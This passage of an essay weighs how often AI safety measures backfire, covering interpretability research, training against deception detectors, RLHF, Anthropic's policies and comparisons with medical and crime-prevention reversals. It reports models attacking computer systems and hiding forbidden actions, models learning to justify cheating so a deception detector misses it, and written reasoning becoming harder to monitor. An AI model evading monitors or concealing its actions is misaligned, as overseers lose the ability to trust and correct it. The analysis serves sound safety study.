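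OpenAI researchers found something similar in 2025 with a version of GPT-4o that they had trained to cheat. The model gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but a sparse autoencoder showed that a feature linked to a "toxic persona" was more active than in the original model.

These successes are compatible with Google DeepMind's result. A probe needs labelled examples of the problem, so it suits a company that already knows what it is looking for. An autoencoder learns many features that nobody chose in advance, which can help investigators who don't yet know what is wrong.

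### New findings about neurons

Sparse autoencoders were a response to superposition. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, one of the people who first described superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the idea was mostly a mistake. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found the circuit that they presented as the first example of superposition. They saw a car feature spread across unrelated dog neurons and concluded that the network was storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now thinks they misread the circuit, because no later layer recovers the feature.

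Cammarata proposes instead that neurons grow by adding related meanings. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to also detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons by its most generous measure. The new percentages depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the account a working hypothesis.

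*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, tested the idea on another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations under study for each word raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

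Shone and Dunlap (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

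The strongest challenge so far concerns the number of neurons involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for each word falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, an investigator would have to understand how about 286,000 of them combine to produce one word. This objection does not apply to Cammarata's 90 percent figure, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

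If Cammarata is right, the field's long effort on autoencoders was less necessary than it seemed, and its outlook is better than the disappointments of 2025 suggested. But finding parts of a model that people can interpret does not yet give them a safety tool. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as Google DeepMind had found for autoencoder features. The neurons did help an auditor find hidden behaviours.

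### Anthropic changes its priorities

On December 3, two months after Cammarata's essay, Lindsey (2026) described a change at Anthropic, the company most closely associated with the ambitious programme, in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had historically tried to understand neural networks completely by taking them apart, but over the past year it had shifted its main effort toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

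Lindsey is motivated more by urgency than by disappointment. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

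This weakens an important part of Charbel-Raphaël's case. He argued in 2023 that the first dangerous systems would probably have to reason in English, and that people could monitor this text much more easily than a model's internals. The argument was sound as long as models wrote down most of their thinking. As models write down less and developers accidentally damage the record (Google did so with its misplaced penalty), the internals become more valuable as a second source.

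Anthropic has since trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, and has found what it describes as a mental workspace holding thoughts that don't appear in the model's output. Researchers use these methods to try to answer questions about a particular model without first explaining every part of it.

### Whether publishing the research speeds up AI

The oldest argument that interpretability could do harm is that understanding how a network works can help someone build a more capable one. Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to lead Apollo Research, and Lawrence Chan asked in 2023 whether researchers should publish interpretability findings at all. They thought it depends on how much a finding helps alignment compared with how much it helps capabilities. They recommended publishing most work widely, and showing findings with obvious commercial potential to a few trusted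 people first.

Anna and Ben, who disagreed earlier about the value of time, would also disagree about whether to publish a finding. Suppose it lowers risk by 0.1 percentage points if every company uses it and by 0.02 if only one does. Publishing it brings dangerous AI forward by five days, and keeping it inside one company brings it forward by one. Anna thinks each lost day adds 0.01 points of risk, so on her estimate publishing lowers risk by 0.05 points overall and secrecy lowers it by 0.01. Ben thinks each day adds 0.03 points, so on his estimate publishing raises risk by 0.05 points overall and secrecy raises it by 0.01. Anna would publish, while Ben thinks both options are worse than never having made the discovery.

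Critics' most common example is *induction heads*, which Anthropic's researchers described in 2021 and 2022. An induction head is a mechanism for continuing a pattern. If "Harriet Quill" appears in a story and "Harriet" appears again later, the mechanism finds the earlier "Harriet" and predicts the word that followed it, "Quill". Charbel-Raphaël wrote that understanding this mechanism "has allowed for better architectures", meaning new designs for language models.

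The best-known case is H3, a design that researchers at Stanford and elsewhere published in December 2022. They were working on an alternative to the transformer that needs less computation on long texts but was worse at language. To find out why, they tested it on small puzzles, including one based on induction heads. It did badly, so they added parts that let it recall and compare earlier words, which narrowed the gap with transformers. Several open models now use a successor called Mamba for some of their layers.

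So interpretability contributed to a capability by supplying a diagnostic test, not the design itself. A very similar puzzle, in which a model must recall what was paired with a given item, had been in use since at least 2014, and the designers could probably have found the same weakness with it. Peter Barnett, whom Charbel-Raphaël quotes, knew of only two papers in 2023 that had used interpretability results to improve language models, both from the same laboratory. He expected the number to grow, because trying out designs at random becomes more expensive as models get larger.

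Charbel-Raphaël's other example is weaker. The *logit lens* is a way to read off a model's best guess at the next word before the last layer has finished. A company can save money the same way, by skipping the remaining layers once the guess has settled. But the paper he cites for this doesn't mention the logit lens, so the idea may well have arisen independently.

He later judged his warning about publication mostly wrong. He wrote that interpretability had not significantly improved capabilities and that useful autoencoders probably wouldn't improve them much either. But he would not be very surprised if the research one day led to a new kind of model that learns from far less data. This is more likely if Cammarata is right, because engineers can use a readable network as easily as safety researchers can.

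Interpretability could also speed up AI development by removing obstacles to selling models, which Amodei mentions as an advantage. Banks and other businesses avoid AI for some important decisions because they can't set limits on its errors, and the law requires lenders to explain their decisions on mortgages. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially for "a unique advantage", and urged competitors who disliked this to invest in it too. This resembles Habryka's complaint that RLHF, another safety method, removed what had stopped companies from selling their models. Nobody has yet shown that interpretability has had a comparable effect on sales.

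### Training a model on its own internal signals

Some uses of interpretability could also do harm by making its tools useless. Suppose a detector reads a model's activations and signals when the model is lying. In 1,000 conversations the model lies 100 times, and the detector catches 90. The developer could use the detector only as a check and investigate why the model lies, or it could penalise the model in training every time the detector signals.

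After such training, the detector might catch only five lies. The model may now lie about five times in 1,000, or it may still lie 100 times but in a way the detector misses. The toy model with two neurons shows how the second case can happen. A detector that watches neuron 1 catches lies that produce the readings 1 and 0. If training shifts the pattern to 0 and 1, the detector reads zero even though the model still represents the lie just as clearly.

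Charbel-Raphaël quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to using interpretability in training: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Yet Nanda listed this use as one of interpretability's benefits. He gave an ambitious version, in which the tool is so good that a model can't fool it, and a modest one, in which fooling it is possible but harder than behaving well.

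In 2026 researchers began to test whether the modest version works. Goodfire trained an open model to make fewer false claims, using rewards from a detector of internal signals. The detector ran on a frozen copy of the original model, which processed the new model's answers. Training could therefore change what the new model wrote but not the activations the detector used. A model can still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy represents as true, so the method reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

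Researchers at FAR.AI, a safety organisation, looked for the failure directly by training models on programming tasks that rewarded cheating, with a penalty whenever a detector found signs of deception. Some models learned to justify their cheating in ways that the detector did not flag. But the models stayed honest when the penalty was large enough and the training also kept them close to their original behaviour. On this evidence, the danger is real and depends on how developers train the models.

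Defenders of this research, including Shah in 2023, reply that any technique for building aligned models can teach a model to trick whoever is checking it. The experiments on persuading human checkers showed that RLHF has this weakness. The reply is fair, but companies value internal signals partly as a check that training hasn't touched, and training on those signals would remove that advantage. A developer that trains on one detector needs a different one, kept out of training, to find out whether the first still works.

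No published case shows a company releasing a dangerous model because training had made its detectors unable to detect the danger. For now, the concern is about how people might use interpretability, and some of the people who built the tools share it.

### False assurance and the competition for staff

A more immediate worry is that people trust wrong explanations. Some older methods highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. When researchers scrambled the network's weights to test these methods, several still produced much the same highlights. Those highlights had looked convincing, but they could not have been explaining what the network had learned.

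Exaggerated claims can also influence policy. In his review, Charbel-Raphaël quotes Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, who wrote that work with sparse autoencoders had led to a viral claim that interpretability would soon be solved, and apparently to a policy memo that treated AI safety advocates as silly on the grounds that interpretability had already been solved. This is the closest thing on record to actual harm from interpretability, since someone used the research to argue for fewer precautions. Neither man reports that a government or company acted on the memo.

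Interpretability can also expose false assurance. Some developers use "unlearning" methods to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, from a model. Shone and Dunlap examined several publicly available models treated this way and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A company that had relied on the models' poor test scores would have overestimated their safety.

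These arguments put interpretability at grade 1 on the reversal scale. Critics have described plausible ways it could backfire, and its proponents have conceded that a favourite method did less than they hoped. Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed direction to get more safety out of the work, rather than withdrawing it because it did damage.

The last criticism is that interpretability draws people away from other safety work. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme for new safety researchers, were about interpretability. Charbel-Raphaël also reports that hackathons on the subject attracted about three times as many participants as other technical ones. He thought many of these people would do more good by testing models for dangerous abilities or helping governments write rules. Someone who had run ARENA replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering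 skills, and that participants chose interpretability partly because they had spent a lot of time around people who worked on it.

Charbel-Raphaël's critique rests on the assumption that interpretability researchers would have worked on AI safety anyway. But his own best argument for interpretability is that it attracts people, and he schedules it early in his courses because students find it more engaging than lectures about risk. If it brings in more people than it diverts, other kinds of safety work could end up with more staff. He would rather slow AI down by spreading a culture of safety, which he calls "robustly beneficial". However, the early warnings about AI had a similar aim and probably helped start some of the companies he wants to slow.

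## How often interventions have changed sign

Nobody appears to have counted how many AI safety interventions turned out to do more harm than good. The closest thing is *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026), which gives eight, including political polarisation, false assurance and capability externalities. A list of possible harms can't show how often any of them has happened, or how many interventions caused none.

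### Grades for six cases

The table applies the reversal scale to the five main cases and to the early warnings about AI.

| Intervention | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 2 | OpenAI admitted that rewarding users' approval had helped make ChatGPT flatter people, but it kept using RLHF |
| Responsible scaling policies (Anthropic's pause commitment) | 3 | Karnofsky conceded that the commitment distorted judgements of risk, and Anthropic dropped it partly for that reason |
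| Compute thresholds | 1 | Critics argue that thresholds could mislead the public, but supporters concede only that they are inaccurate |
| Interpretability | 1 | Critics describe ways it could backfire, but its proponents concede only that it has achieved less than they hoped |
| Founding of Anthropic | 2 | Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up a field he thinks is moving too fast |
| Early warnings about AI | 1 or 2 | The warnings helped start the companies, and the grade is 2 only if Habryka counts as a proponent |

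No case reaches grade 4, because nobody has shown net harm. The single grade 3 depends on treating Anthropic's pause commitment as a separate case. If it were graded as part of RSPs as a whole, the grade would be 2, because companies still use RSPs and Karnofsky credits Anthropic's with producing a stronger defence against jailbreaks. The table would then contain no grade 3.

Karnofsky's concession is also weaker evidence than it looks. People tend to believe an admission when it goes against the speaker's interests. But the promise to pause was a burden on Anthropic, and saying it did harm helped justify dropping it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin put Karnofsky's family's stake in the company at tens and conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the worry about bias "totally legitimate" and said he wasn't asking anyone to trust him. He may still be right about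 the pause, since Habryka, one of Anthropic's critics, also thought the old policy was unworkable.

### Other candidates

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Dickens (2026) argues that these controls have almost no downside and that, by slowing AI development in other countries, they make a pause easier to coordinate. Dickens rejects the objection that the controls encourage other countries to build their own chip industries, on the principle that making something harder doesn't make it easier. That principle is too simple, since a shortage of chips gave DeepSeek a reason to look for cheaper ways to train models, although it might have found them anyway.

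A commenter on the same post had a different objection, that the controls make international cooperation on AI harder. Karnofsky thinks a large American lead could help cooperation, because the United States could propose a deal from a position of strength. Nobody has tested either prediction, and export controls are at grade 1.

Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, saw both pros and cons in the controls and reported changing his mind about a related policy. In 2022 Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, had weakly favoured subsidies for American chip factories and AI research. A year later he weakly expected them to do net harm, partly because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner, and he added that more analysis could change his mind again. Experts rarely record a change of sign like this, but he was never confident in either direction, so his case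 is weak evidence about measures once thought robustly positive.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. Critics complained that the secrecy hampered outside research and gave OpenAI publicity. If the publicity drew money and talent into language models, the staged release had a capability externality, but that effect is hard to separate from the interest GPT-2 would have attracted anyway. The staged release gets a grade of 1 at most.

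The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories didn't pause, so critics can only point to the effects of asking for one. Three of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought campaigning for a pause was bad. One of them, Nora Belrose, had argued that a pause would force safety researchers to test their ideas on weak models and would drive other research to places with looser rules.

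Karnofsky thought a pause could be good or bad depending on its design. In *We're Not Ready* he guessed that a ban on larger training runs would probably be good if Congress passed it with broad public support, even with weak enforcement at first, but that a similar ban would be bad if it rested on executive orders that the next president was likely to overturn. He had little confidence in either guess. The pause letter is at grade 1.

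Tests for dangerous capabilities have drawn more criticism. Dickens objects that testing a model doesn't make it safe, that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that companies may train their models to pass. Training to pass could do harm if it lets a dangerous model appear safe. Open Philanthropy, which has funded such tests, wrote that they were "not on track for the role they are expected to play", because models were already scoring close to the maximum on some of them. It conceded that the tests fall short, but not that they do harm, so capability testing stays at grade 1.

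Karnofsky comes closer to a concession on unusual corporate structures. Around 2020, he liked the idea of AI companies having governance that would let them sacrifice profit for safety. He told Wiblin that few other measures seemed likely to hold up and prove positive. OpenAI began under the control of a non-profit, and Anthropic has a trust that can gradually appoint a majority of its board. By 2025 he was "less positive" about the approach and thought such arrangements could go wrong in unexpected ways and provoke a backlash, some of which he had already seen. This case arguably reaches grade 2, although he still considers Anthropic's trust a worthwhile experiment.

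A weak safety standard can also backfire, at least in theory, if regulators apply it only to the specialist firm that adapts a general-purpose AI system for a particular use. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, which models a regulator, the company that makes the system, and the specialist.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that, without any law, the AI company does 6 units of safety work and a hospital adapting its model adds 2, for a total of 8. A new law then requires the hospital's finished product to reach 7. The company knows the hospital must make up any shortfall, so it does only 4 units and leaves 3 to the hospital. The law has lowered the total from 8 to 7.

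In Laufer and colleagues' model, suitable standards for both firms can improve both safety and performance, because each firm can rely on the other to do its part. This is an argument against regulating only the uses of AI, the approach some opponents of compute thresholds prefer. But the result depends on the model's assumptions, and no actual law has been shown to have this effect.

### Measures with little backfire criticism

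Almost no one has argued that legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies would backfire. Dickens calls it "another free win" because employees could more safely reveal dangerous behaviour, which might build support for stronger laws, but expects it to have only a small effect on the risk of extinction. Dickens also doesn't think it would do meaningful harm to require companies to tell the government about large training runs in advance, but can't see what this would achieve by itself.

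Securing model weights against theft is more ambitious, and critics mostly say it is too hard or achieves too little. Dickens thinks effective requirements would be very good, but current security can't stop the most sophisticated thieves. Karnofsky says one company's security does little if its rivals have similar models, because a government that can't steal from one will steal from another. For example, if ten companies each have an independent 90 percent chance of keeping thieves out, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35 percent.

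Protection against sabotage doesn't have this weakness. If attackers tamper with the models of seven companies out of ten, people can still rely on the other three, and each further company that protects itself adds one more reliable model. Karnofsky has therefore begun to favour it over protection against theft, though he and Wiblin could also think of ways it might backfire.

Security measures can create new dangers. A commenter on Schmied's list pointed out that security software often has wide access to the systems it protects, and that attackers have long broken in through it. Tools that monitor or restrain AI models could have the same flaw, though the commenter didn't give an example from an AI company.

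These measures may have escaped criticism because they are sound, or because nobody expects much from them. RLHF and Anthropic attracted critics after they had changed the industry. If whistleblower protection brought down a leading company or caused a political crisis, people would probably argue that it had backfired.

### Why the tally is not a rate

The six cases in the table were included because they drew criticism, so the table doesn't show that one in six safety interventions gets reversed. Suppose that ten of 100 measures are later reversed, and that eight of those ten cause a public dispute, as do 18 of the other 90. Among the disputed measures, the reversal rate is 8 in 26, or 31 percent, although the rate for all 100 is 10 percent.

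Grade 1 is also easy to reach. When Wiblin asked Karnofsky about backfire risks, Karnofsky gave alignment research as an example of something that "seems really nice". Within a few minutes they had suggested that it could draw people away from a better approach, make companies overconfident, or help a small group seize power. Karnofsky also mentioned researchers who do great work but annoy one important person. If every such argument counted, nearly all safety work would be at grade 1. The scale requires a serious critique, but deciding which critiques are serious takes judgement.

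Other biases make the grades too low. Grades 2 and 3 usually require someone to admit a problem. Karnofsky and Amodei have written at length about the weaknesses of their own strategies, but if a less open company noticed that a safety measure was doing harm and quietly dropped it, the measure would stay at grade 1. Some cases are also too new to grade well. The European Commission could not enforce the duties attached to its compute threshold until August 2026, so the threshold's supporters have had only a few months to see enforcement and reconsider.

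Six cases would be too few even without these problems. A simple way to see this is to start by treating every possible reversal rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After k reversals in n cases, the average estimate of the rate is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

One reversal in six cases gives an estimated reversal rate of (1 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 25 percent. If the assumptions hold, there is a 95 percent probability that the true rate is between about 4 and 58 percent. The estimate depends heavily on how a reversal is defined and how many cases are included.

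| What counts as a reversal | Reversals | Cases | Average estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone shows net harm (grade 4) | 0 | 6 | 13% | 0–41% |
| Proponents withdraw or rebuild the measure (grade 3) | 1 | 6 | 25% | 4–58% |
| Proponents concede a real harm (grade 2 or higher) | 3 | 6 | 50% | 18–82% |
| Grade 3, with seven more measures added | 1 | 13 | 13% | 2–34% |

The seven added measures are export controls, GPT-2's staged release, the pause letter, capability testing, unusual corporate structures, weight security and whistleblower protection. None of them reaches grade 3, so adding them nearly halves the estimate, even though it provides no new evidence about the original six.

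A longer list would lower the average estimate further. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked about 53 goals that people might pursue to reduce extreme risks from AI. If people had pursued all 53 and reversed only one, the average estimate would be about 4 percent. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, but they are not.

A fairer count would start from a list written before the results were known. Muehlhauser's 12 ideas from April 2023 are one possibility. Some, such as incident reporting, have since become law in California and New York, while others, such as a licence to develop the most advanced models, have not. However, he warned that any of the 12 could do net harm. Because he didn't present them as robustly positive, they can't show how often people who make that claim are wrong.

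### What people in the field believe

In a footnote to *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Schmied gave a personal estimate of "maybe 60%" that AI safety work has been net positive so far, but had not considered the matter carefully and would change the number easily. That leaves a 40% chance that the work had no net effect or made things worse, which is far from the confidence the word "robust" suggests.

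Such numbers are hard to compare because people define them differently. Wiblin first asked Karnofsky whether a project could be 60 percent likely to help and 40 percent likely to be "neutral or harmful". He then said that most safety work will probably make no difference, and that his 60 to 40 applied only to the cases where it does. Suppose a project has a 90 percent chance of making no difference, a 6 percent chance of helping and a 4 percent chance of doing harm. Its odds are 60 to 40 under the second definition but 6 to 94 under the first.

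The best survey on whether a particular intervention does more good than harm is Ajeya Cotra's *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (requests for proposals), from November 2023. Of the 30 people who replied, 25 supported her plan to fund better measurements of language models. Cotra ran the survey because she worried about the *unilateralist's curse*. If ten funders can each launch a risky project alone, the most optimistic one will launch it even if the other nine are right to hold back. She therefore asked whether funding the work would be "positive or negative", taking everything into account except opportunity cost.

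Of the 25 supporters, 11 chose "positive" and 14 only "lean positive". Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 53 percent of those she asked would have been supporters. But 11 of the 30 who replied said their instinctive reaction was to feel torn.

The question's wording makes respondents look more confident than they were. They could answer "positive" if they were as sure as they ever get about disputed questions of AI strategy, and Cotra noted in the instructions that for some people this might mean a probability of only 55 percent. The question also excluded opportunity cost, and therefore most displacement. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered "positive" but thought there was about a 50 percent chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time.

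Habryka guessed that general interpretability research, one of the main cases, was worth its cost and net positive, but he was less sure of either than he was about Cotra's project.

The interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. Five of the 17 experts thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR.AI, said the community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". The interviews were loosely structured and not everyone discussed every topic, so the counts can't show whether most of the experts held a particular view, as a commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* pointed out.

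Räuker and Aird's survey for Rethink Priorities covered far more interventions. They sent it to 229 people with knowledge of AI governance in October and November 2022, and 107 replied. They asked respondents how they would feel about funding each of 53 goals, which is close to asking whether each goal would do good. Rethink Priorities shares the results only on request, so there are no public figures to add to the tally.

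The survey closed around the time ChatGPT came out. A member of the Rethink Priorities team that worked on it later wrote that the list of goals might now seem to have odd omissions, and that the team might run a follow-up. Asking the same people about the same 53 goals again would show how many goals they had once found attractive but now considered harmful. This would still measure opinion, but because the list was already set, the goals could not have been picked for having turned out badly.

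## How often accepted measures are reversed in medicine and social policy

Doctors and criminologists can often run randomised trials to find out whether an accepted measure does harm. The results give a rough idea of how often accepted measures turn out badly, although AI safety differs from both fields in important ways.

### Medical reversals

Doctors have adopted many treatments because they seemed to make sense, and researchers tested them properly only years later. In a *medical reversal*, a trial shows that an established practice is no better than the simpler or older care it was supposed to improve on.

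*A decade of reversal* (2013) reviewed every original article that one leading journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested an established practice. The practice failed in 146 of them and held up in 138, and the other 79 were inconclusive. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) examined about 3,000 trials and found 396 reversals, after excluding 19 contradicted by systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* did the same for cancer journals.

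| Review | Trials or articles testing an established practice | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal*, one journal | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues, three journals | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

These shares are probably higher than the rate for medicine as a whole. In the 2013 review, new treatments beat existing ones in 77 percent of the articles that tested them, while established practices beat a lesser standard in only 38 percent. The gap probably exists because researchers retest old practices when they have some reason to doubt them and journals prefer striking results, not because new treatments are twice as reliable as old ones.

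Still, the doubts were often justified. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of medical research, told Ipaktchian (2012) that doctors had adopted many of the failed practices long ago with little or no evidence.

Ioannidis examined a related question in 2005, whether the most cited clinical studies held up when other researchers repeated them. According to *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* (da Costa, Neves and Amaral, 2024), he found that later work had confirmed 44 percent of the studies, contradicted 16 percent, and shown that another 16 percent overstated the effect. Nobody had retested the remaining 24 percent, so about 21 percent of the retested studies were contradicted.

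The newer figures are better. Da Costa and colleagues looked at 89 studies with more than 2,000 citations each. Only 24 had a suitable replication, but the replications supported 20 of those, and the original effects were on average about as large as those in the replications. Medicine may have improved since the 1990s, partly because researchers must now register many trials in advance, though 24 studies are too few to be sure.

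### Useless and harmful practices

A medical reversal need not involve harm. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* uses the term for a current practice that turns out to be "ineffective or harmful". By that standard, Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders were a reversal, although nobody showed that autoencoders had made anyone less safe. Rates of medical reversal are therefore too high as estimates of how often a measure thought to help turns out to harm.

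Herrera-Perez and colleagues summarise 20 of their reversals in detail. In about 12 of these, the trial found neither a benefit nor clear harm. For example, American surgeons operate on more than 465,000 people a year for a torn meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee. In a trial of patients who also had arthritis, those who had surgery were as mobile after six months as those who had started with physiotherapy.

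In four of the 20, patients did clearly worse on an important outcome. One trial tested a machine that compresses the chest after a cardiac arrest, because paramedics tire and push less deeply over time. Only 3.1 percent of the patients treated with the machine left hospital with good brain function, compared with 7.5 percent of those treated by hand. In another trial, people on a weight-loss programme lost 3.5 kilograms over two years if they wore an activity tracker and 5.9 kilograms if they didn't.

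The remaining four had either extra complications without the expected benefit or both good and bad effects. Compression stockings, for instance, did not prevent blood clots after a stroke, and 5 percent of patients who wore them had complications, compared with 1 percent of those who did not.

Three of the four clearly harmful practices did harm by replacing a better one. For example, a patient whose heart has stopped is worse off with chest compressions from a machine than from a paramedic, but probably better off than with none. The exception is the activity tracker, which researchers added to a programme that worked better without it.

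If four in 20 is typical, about 5 percent of the established practices in the three journals did worse than the alternative. Counting the four with complications or mixed effects would raise this to 10 percent. These figures are rough because the researchers chose the 20 examples for variety rather than at random. But *How doctors are betraying the Hippocratic oath*, by Harris and Buchbinder, cites a similar proportion for medical care in general, with about 30 percent ineffective and another 10 percent harmful.

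### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

One of the best-known harmful social programmes was meant to keep boys out of trouble. Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard professor of medicine and social ethics, believed that a steady adult friend could improve a boy's character. His staff chose 650 boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class parts of two Massachusetts towns (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019, *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*). Psychologists matched the boys in pairs on 142 characteristics, such as health, aggressiveness and home life, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get help.

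The programme started in June 1939. Counsellors visited each boy about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to church and summer camp, and advised their families. The other boys got no special services. Wartime shortages reduced the study to 506 boys in 1942 and ended the programme in 1945.

According to Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, researchers who checked on the boys in 1948 and 1956 found that the help had no measurable effect on crime. The criminologist Joan McCord traced nearly all of them in the 1970s, when they were in their mid-forties. The men who had received help did no better on any outcome than those who had not. They were more likely to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, to have high blood pressure or heart trouble, to have died before 35, and, if they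 had committed a crime, to have committed another. McCord tested several explanations, and perhaps the most important was that the boys had picked up bad behaviour from each other.

Welsh and colleagues went back to the death records 72 years after the programme ended. By then 231 of the 253 treated men had died, compared with 215 of the 253 others. Among complete pairs, the treated men were 5 percent more likely to have died, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers found no significant difference in deaths before the age of 40, but only 32 men in the study had died that young, so the data are consistent with anything from a 45 percent reduction in early deaths to more than a doubling. They did not re-examine the programme's effect on crime.

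An evaluator would have called the programme useless in 1956, harmful in 1979 and unproven in 2019, at least for length of life. Even 72 years is a short time for anyone worried about the kind of mistake medieval Christians might have made about the distant future.

### Scared Straight

The evidence of harm is stronger for Scared Straight and similar programmes, which take teenagers to prison to see life there and hear from inmates, in the hope that fear will keep them from crime. Cochrane's *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* covers nine trials with 946 young people, run in eight American states between 1967 and 1992. In each trial, researchers assigned some teenagers to a visit and others to nothing, either at random or by a similar method such as odd and even numbers.

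Taken together, the seven trials with usable official records show that a visit multiplied the odds of offending by 1.68 (95 percent interval 1.20 to 2.36). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40 percent of teenagers would have offended without a visit, the odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.68 gives 1.12, which corresponds to 53 percent, so the visits would create 13 extra offenders per 100 teenagers. The result held when the reviewers removed a trial with poor randomisation and another that had lost track of many participants.

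One evaluator suggested that some teenagers took the inmates' intimidation as a challenge to prove that they weren't scared. These programmes would be grade 4 on the reversal scale, higher than any of the AI cases. Some remained in use after the trials.

Most of the trials would not have revealed the problem on their own. Only two of the seven found a statistically significant increase in offending, although the other five also found an increase. That is about what one would expect, because the nine trials averaged 105 participants, and a trial of that size has only about a one in four chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 53 percent. Someone who read a single trial would probably have concluded that the programme had no effect.

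### How much more common uselessness is

Both programmes became famous because they seemed to do harm, so they can't show how common harm is. In 2014 two criminologists counted harmful results more broadly, using 15 systematic reviews from the Campbell Collaboration, a network that reviews research on social policy. The reviews covered 574 evaluations of programmes for offenders, families and children. All the evaluations had control groups, and together they produced 645 results. Of these, 22 were significantly harmful, 391 showed no significant effect, and 232 were beneficial.

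| Evidence | No clear effect | Harmful | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and Buchbinder's figures for medical care | 30% | 10% | 3 to 1 |
| Twenty medical reversals in detail | 12 | 4 | 3 to 1 |
| Crime-prevention results | 391 | 22 | 18 to 1 |

So a disappointing measure is somewhere between 3 and 18 times as likely to be useless as harmful. The crime-prevention ratio could be wrong in either direction. Even if none of the programmes had any effect, about 16 of the 645 results would appear harmful by chance under the usual significance test, so some of the 22 harmful results are probably flukes. But small trials can fail to detect real harm, as five of the Scared Straight trials did. Harmful results are also easy to overlook, since 15 of the 22 came from dissertations and unpublished reports.

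Harm was more common in some types of programme than in others. It appeared in two of the seven evaluations of Scared Straight and five of the 32 evaluations of military-style boot camps, but in only one of 53 evaluations of school anti-bullying programmes. Ten of the 22 studies that reported harm also reported neutral or good results on some other outcome, so a harmful result does not always mean that the programme did net harm.

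### What carries over to AI safety

AI safety differs from medicine and crime prevention in ways that change how many measures do harm, how many harmful ones people notice, or both. The share of trusted AI safety measures that do harm may therefore differ from about 3 to 10 percent, the estimate you would get by applying those fields' figures directly.

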